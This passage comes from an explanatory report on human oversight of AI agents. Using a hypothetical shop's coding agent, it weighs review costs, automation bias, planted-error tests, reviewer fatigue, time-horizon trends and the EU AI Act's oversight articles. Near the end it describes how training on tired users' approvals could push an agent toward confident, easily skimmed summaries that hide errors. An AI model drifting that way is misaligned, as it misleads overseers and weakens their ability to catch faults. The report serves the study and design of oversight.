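All these designs try to improve a single decision. People might also learn from experience how far to trust a system, if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of five reasoning questions with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never in the conversations before a final test question.

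When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. When they did not see it, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no significant advantage for the better model. People evidently could tell little from the conversations alone about which model to trust. They also tended to rely heavily on the models from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of errors.

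An assistant that is always wrong is much easier to learn about than one that is wrong on a few recognisable cases. The experiment therefore shows that people can calibrate their trust to an assistant's average accuracy if they get feedback, but it does not show whether they would learn the finer distinctions that raised the engineer's accuracy from 90% to 94%. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had done, so feedback may help with those too.

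Code review provides such feedback slowly and unevenly. An engineer who wrongly rejects a good change may never find out, and one who approves the faulty payment key learns of the mistake only when the bank next loses a reply. The shop could speed this up by recording the checker's labels, sorted by type of change, and adding the result whenever a test or customer complaint shows who was right. Without the sorting, the engineer would see the 90% but not the 60%.

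### What better reliance costs

Most of these measures take time. In the 2025 experiment, when the model's answer was right, people spent 1.05 minutes on a question if they saw only the answer and 1.24 minutes if they also saw sources. When the answer was wrong, sources raised the time from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes, probably because some people noticed a conflict and tried to resolve it, which is a good use of time. Leaving people to work out the advised number of beans themselves nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice, relative to their first answer, but did not make their reliance more appropriate.

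People may also dislike the designs that protect them. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. The half of participants who most enjoyed demanding thought benefited more from the forcing designs, but this was also the group that liked them significantly less than the ordinary ones. Highlighting uncertain words made people rate GPT-4o's advice as less accurate and less helpful, even though the advice was the same. A company that chose a design by user satisfaction would probably drop the highlighting and keep the explanations, which people rate highly whether the answer is right or wrong.

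The shop can save time by asking for independent judgement only where it is likely to change the result. If the engineer needs 10 minutes to judge a change before seeing the checker's label, doing this for 100 changes takes 1,000 minutes. Doing it only for the 20 payments changes takes 200 minutes and still produces the four extra correct decisions, because the engineer should follow the checker on the other 80 anyway. Each extra correct decision then takes 50 minutes of the engineer's time, which is worthwhile if a wrong decision about payments code costs the shop more than that time is worth on average. One night of double charges would easily cost more.

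## Allocating tasks in AI-assisted work

An engineering team saves time by asking for the engineer's own judgement only on payments changes, but this assumes that the engineer's judgement improves those changes. A company that divides work between people and AI needs to know when the two do better together than either would alone.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). Positive numbers mean that people and AI did better together.

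| Together, compared with | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

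AI clearly helped people. But on average the combination did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

One of the studies gave people advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. Their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, better than either managed separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues fits this pattern, since people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI.

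The better of the two is a demanding standard. A company may not know in advance which one is better, and in a small experiment the apparent winner may have been partly lucky. The comparison also does not measure how people cope when the AI is unavailable.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the shop's engineer does. Approving a code change is a decision, the kind of task on which combinations did worse, while writing one is creating content. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand. Their average was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide little evidence on whether dividing the work is better than giving a person the final decision.

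These experiments predate today's coding agents. If the pattern still holds, combinations should fall short more often as AI improves, because AI will be better alone at more tasks. Newer studies show that people still gain from better AI, but they don't show how much people add to it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, people had eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. Those with the newer of two models needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This result compares two human-AI combinations, so the person's contribution could be large or small in both. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues did contribute by fixing some of the silent defects, but their agent was wrong unusually often.

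### Which changes go live unread?

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 100 changes a week, 20 of them to payments code, and a careful review takes 10 minutes. Reading everything would take almost 17 hours. As in the earlier example, 1% of changes contain a serious error and the engineer catches 70% of those. A review then pays for itself only if an error would cost more than

10 / (0.01 × 0.70) ≈ 1,430 minutes of work

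A night of double charges, at 1,800 minutes, is above this line. A broken page layout that someone can restore in an hour is far below it, so the shop can let the other 80 changes go live after automatic checks alone.

Under this arrangement, some serious errors will come from changes that looked harmless. A new page layout might let an impatient customer press "Pay" twice, although nobody touched the payments code. The engineer could read four of the 80 changes each week to see whether the agent is getting worse, but with such a small sample, it would take a long time to tell. If the error rate rose to 5%, the engineer would find about one error every seven weeks. An automatic block on second charges for the same order would protect customers sooner.

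The evidence for leaving routine changes unread is indirect. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the rate of later fixes stayed steady, which suggests that much of the human review added little but doesn't show which changes were safe to skip.

### When the engineer judges first, and when the agent stops

Before opening the agent's code for each of the 20 payments changes, the engineer could write down what should happen after a lost reply and which key each attempt should carry. At 10 minutes each, this takes 200 minutes a week. Making people think first did not raise overall accuracy in the meal experiment, and the bird and hotel results suggest doing so only where the person knows more than the AI. The engineer should therefore answer questions about how this bank behaves, which they may remember from past incidents, and leave the details of the programming language to the agent.

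The agent can use Horvitz's threshold rule to decide when to ask ordinary questions. However confident the agent is, the shop should require it to stop before charging or refunding real cards, deleting records or changing how payment keys work. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent offer several options when it stops, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

Adding more stops can make the shop less safe. Suppose the agent stops for approval 50 times a day, including before every dangerous action, but the engineer is so tired of requests that they recognise only 30% of the dangerous ones. If the agent stopped only 10 times a day, it might catch 75% of the dangerous actions and the engineer might recognise 60% of those. The engineer would then block 45% of all dangerous actions instead of 30%. These figures are invented, and the results from Anthropic's testers are too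 uncertain to show how quickly attention falls as requests increase.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a batch. The engineer is then interrupted less often and can see how related edits fit together. But the agent may build a whole batch on a wrong assumption about the bank, so the question about lost replies still has to come first.

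### Practice and planted errors

The engineer also needs to stay capable of judging payments code. Suppose they write one payments change a week by hand, which takes three hours, the same time as 18 reviews. The agent can then review the engineer's code, so the practice doesn't have to lower quality. Since cognitive skills seem to fade faster than manual ones, the engineer should choose work that involves tracing a fault or deciding how the service should behave, and let the agent do the repetitive typing.

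Three hours a week is a guess, because neither the practice rules for pilots and reactor operators nor the study by Casner and colleagues shows how much practice a code reviewer needs. A new engineer who has never written payments code would need more.

The shop can test whether reviews work by planting known errors among real changes. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, moved to other work or retrained. If the engineer approves a planted error, software has to stop it from going live.

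The shop can learn very little from a single miss, because an engineer who catches 70% of errors misses three in ten. With two planted errors a week, the shop would have 20 results after ten weeks. If the engineer caught 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%. At the earlier figures, reviewing payments changes is worthwhile only if the engineer catches more than about 56% of errors. That threshold falls within the interval, so even ten weeks of testing would not settle whether the reviews are worthwhile.

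The test also changes how engineers review. At a 1% error rate, twenty payments changes a week contain one real error every five weeks, while the shop plants two every week. An engineer who finds errors that often will probably look harder than one who almost never does. This is good for customers, but it means the score overstates how well the engineer would review without the test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the score. If managers used it to set pay, engineers might learn to recognise planted errors instead of real ones.

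### When nobody competent is available

Suppose the payments engineer is on holiday and the only person free has never worked on payments. That person could approve the agent's changes, but beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only about 17% of silent defects. At that rate, a 10-minute review saves about three minutes of later work. It also leaves a record that someone reviewed the change, which may discourage others from checking it.

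The shop would do better to hold payments changes until the engineer returns. If a fault is already charging customers twice, the colleague can switch off automatic retries or restore the previous version, as long as the shop has rehearsed both. Neither requires much understanding of the code, but some payments will fail and improvements will be delayed. This follows Bainbridge's advice to shut a process down when doing so is simple and cheap.

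Holding changes works only for a while. If the shop regularly has nobody who can judge payments code, it has to train or hire someone, or pay another company to run its payments. It can also let the agent continue with automatic checks alone, but it should choose this openly and not disguise it with an unqualified person's approval.

### What the whole plan costs

Together, these choices take the engineer a little over nine hours a week:

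| Task | Minutes a week |
|---|---|
| Read 4 of the 80 changes outside payments | 40 |
| Judge 20 payments changes before seeing the agent's code | 200 |
| Answer 10 questions from the agent | 50 |
| Write one payments change by hand | 180 |
| Prepare and review two planted errors | 60 |
| Rehearse a failure for two hours a month | 30 |
| **Total** | **560** |

That is much less than the 1,000 minutes needed to read every change. But almost half of it (270 minutes) is spent on practice, planted errors and rehearsals, which don't get any changes approved. A manager who measures output will be tempted to cut these first.

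The temptation grows with the agent's output. If the agent proposes 200 changes a week and the time for the first three rows doubles, the total rises to 850 minutes. An engineer with 10 hours a week for this work would be 250 minutes short and could make up the difference by dropping the other three rows. The shop would not notice the loss until a later failure.

To keep the whole plan within 10 hours, the shop would have to limit the agent to about 114 changes a week. This is similar to Bainbridge's proposal to run a computer at a pace people can follow, and it is just as unattractive commercially. Otherwise, the shop has to reduce the judgement each change needs. For example, the engineer could turn what they know about lost replies into an automatic test, so that they don't have to answer the same question on every change.

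### As the agent's tasks get longer

The plan assumes that reviewing a change always takes 10 minutes, but agents can now take on much larger tasks. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

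If a 10-minute review covers work that would take a person an hour, then at the same ratio, 27 hours of work takes four and a half hours to review. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for another year, it would be about ten times longer, and one review would take more than a working week. The engineer would also have a harder judgment to make, because a model fails half the tasks at its horizon.

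The trend in time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats the human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. With such an error, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

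Work inside companies may also be messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. The horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. A reviewer at the shop may therefore face hours of agent work at a time, but probably not weeks of it yet.

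Checkable answers help with the parts of a long task that can be tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. As automatic tests take over the checkable parts, people will be left mainly with questions such as whether the agent built the right thing. These questions take longer to answer, and feedback on them comes more slowly.

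### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 position paper that companies cannot fix this by telling users to review more carefully. They say that using agents shifts people into watching and approving, which gives them less practice at the work and weakens the judgement they need to approve it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that this could make the agents worse too. Developers often train models on signals such as whether users approved the result. A tired engineer may approve a change because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour such summaries even if nobody intends it, and the next error will be harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect this effect but do not measure it in a working system. To detect it, they suggest tracking whether an agent's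 style changes as its users show more signs of fatigue.

Their proposals divide responsibility between developers and the companies that use agents. Developers should build agents that let people give their own answer first, or choose whether to see the AI's answer at all. At high-stakes points, the agent might ask what assumption an approval depends on. Companies should schedule breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They should also avoid asking people to oversee work they benefit from approving. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on the number of changes released has a reason not to find problems in them.

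Mitchell and colleagues do not test these measures, separately or together, and some conflict with each other. Asking for a justification at every approval may keep the engineer thinking at first but become routine by the afternoon. Rotation prevents fatigue but gives each engineer less time to learn the payments service.

The central claim is also stronger than the evidence for it, much of which concerns people who used AI to do a task rather than people who oversaw an agent. For example, one cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The Norwegian colonoscopy study found no significant loss after doctors stopped using AI. An engineer who predicts how the code should handle a lost reply uses some of the relevant skill while overseeing. It seems likely that passive approval lets skills fade, but less likely that all oversight does.

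Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because no display can relieve a person who has been approving requests all day.

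### The case for taking people out of the loop

If people review badly and reviewing makes them worse, a company might reasonably stop asking them to review. Monperrus argues for this in routine code review, and Anthropic acted on a similar argument when it replaced most permission requests with an automatic check. The results on hotel reviews support both arguments. When the AI does better alone, giving a person the final word can worsen the outcome as well as delay it.

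Automatic checks also make better use of what the engineer knows. If the engineer spends an hour writing a test that simulates a lost reply, the test can run on every later change. Judging the 20 payments changes takes 200 minutes every week, and the engineer may still miss the faulty key.

However, the test catches only a fault somebody thought of, and the shop's original tests left out lost replies. Someone has to know enough about payments to notice such gaps. If the shop removes people from review and gives them no other practice, it may eventually have nobody who can write the next test. Gan and Gan describe this problem in their model of skill and checkers.

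People may also still be the better judges of open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Supporters of automatic review can answer that most code changes are smaller and easier to test than Epoch's tasks, and that an engineer who misses most silent defects would not meet a high standard either.

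Another version of the case is that developers will align AI systems so well with what people want that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that the usual training relies on the preferences of the same people whose judgement is in question. That is a good reason to stop counting approvals from tired people as evidence of quality, but developers could do so without keeping a person at every step. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that safety frameworks and regulations now require oversight, but this doesn't show that oversight works.

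The shop can settle part of this disagreement by running its planted errors through the automatic checks as well as past the engineer. If the checks catch every page-layout error the engineer catches, and someone can quickly notice and undo a bad layout, human approval of layouts adds almost nothing. If the engineer catches payments errors that the checks miss, review is still useful there, and each of those errors suggests a new test. Planted errors can't reveal faults that nobody has imagined, so the shop would still need the block on second charges and someone able to investigate when it triggers.

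### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. The shop's coding agent would probably not be classed as high-risk, but an AI system that decided which customers could buy on credit might be.

The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has compiled the text as amended in July 2026. Article 14 mainly covers how providers (the companies that develop these systems) design them, and Article 26 covers deployers (the organisations that use them).

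| Requirement | Who is responsible | What the articles leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults | Provider | What share of faults they should be able to catch |
| Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Provider | Whether being aware of it reduces it |
| Overseers can override the output or stop the system safely | Provider | How quickly they must recognise the need |
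| Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | How to test competence, how much unaided practice people need and how many cases one person may oversee |

The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and how people use it. That flexibility is sensible in a law that covers both medical devices and hiring software, but it also means a company could appoint a trained overseer, give them a stop button and never find out whether they notice errors. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar criticism of governance frameworks, which list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

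Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. The articles do not specify what a deployer should do when no competent overseer is available. Since Article 26 requires one, the safest reading is that the system should not run without one.

None of these duties applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

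The amendments also soften a separate training duty. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. The Act directs the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could fill some of the gaps.

Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks could work better than pairing people did in cockpit crews and other teams, where pairs made about as many automation-bias errors as individuals. But both people would start from the system's proposed match, and the Act does not require either to compare the faces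 before seeing it.
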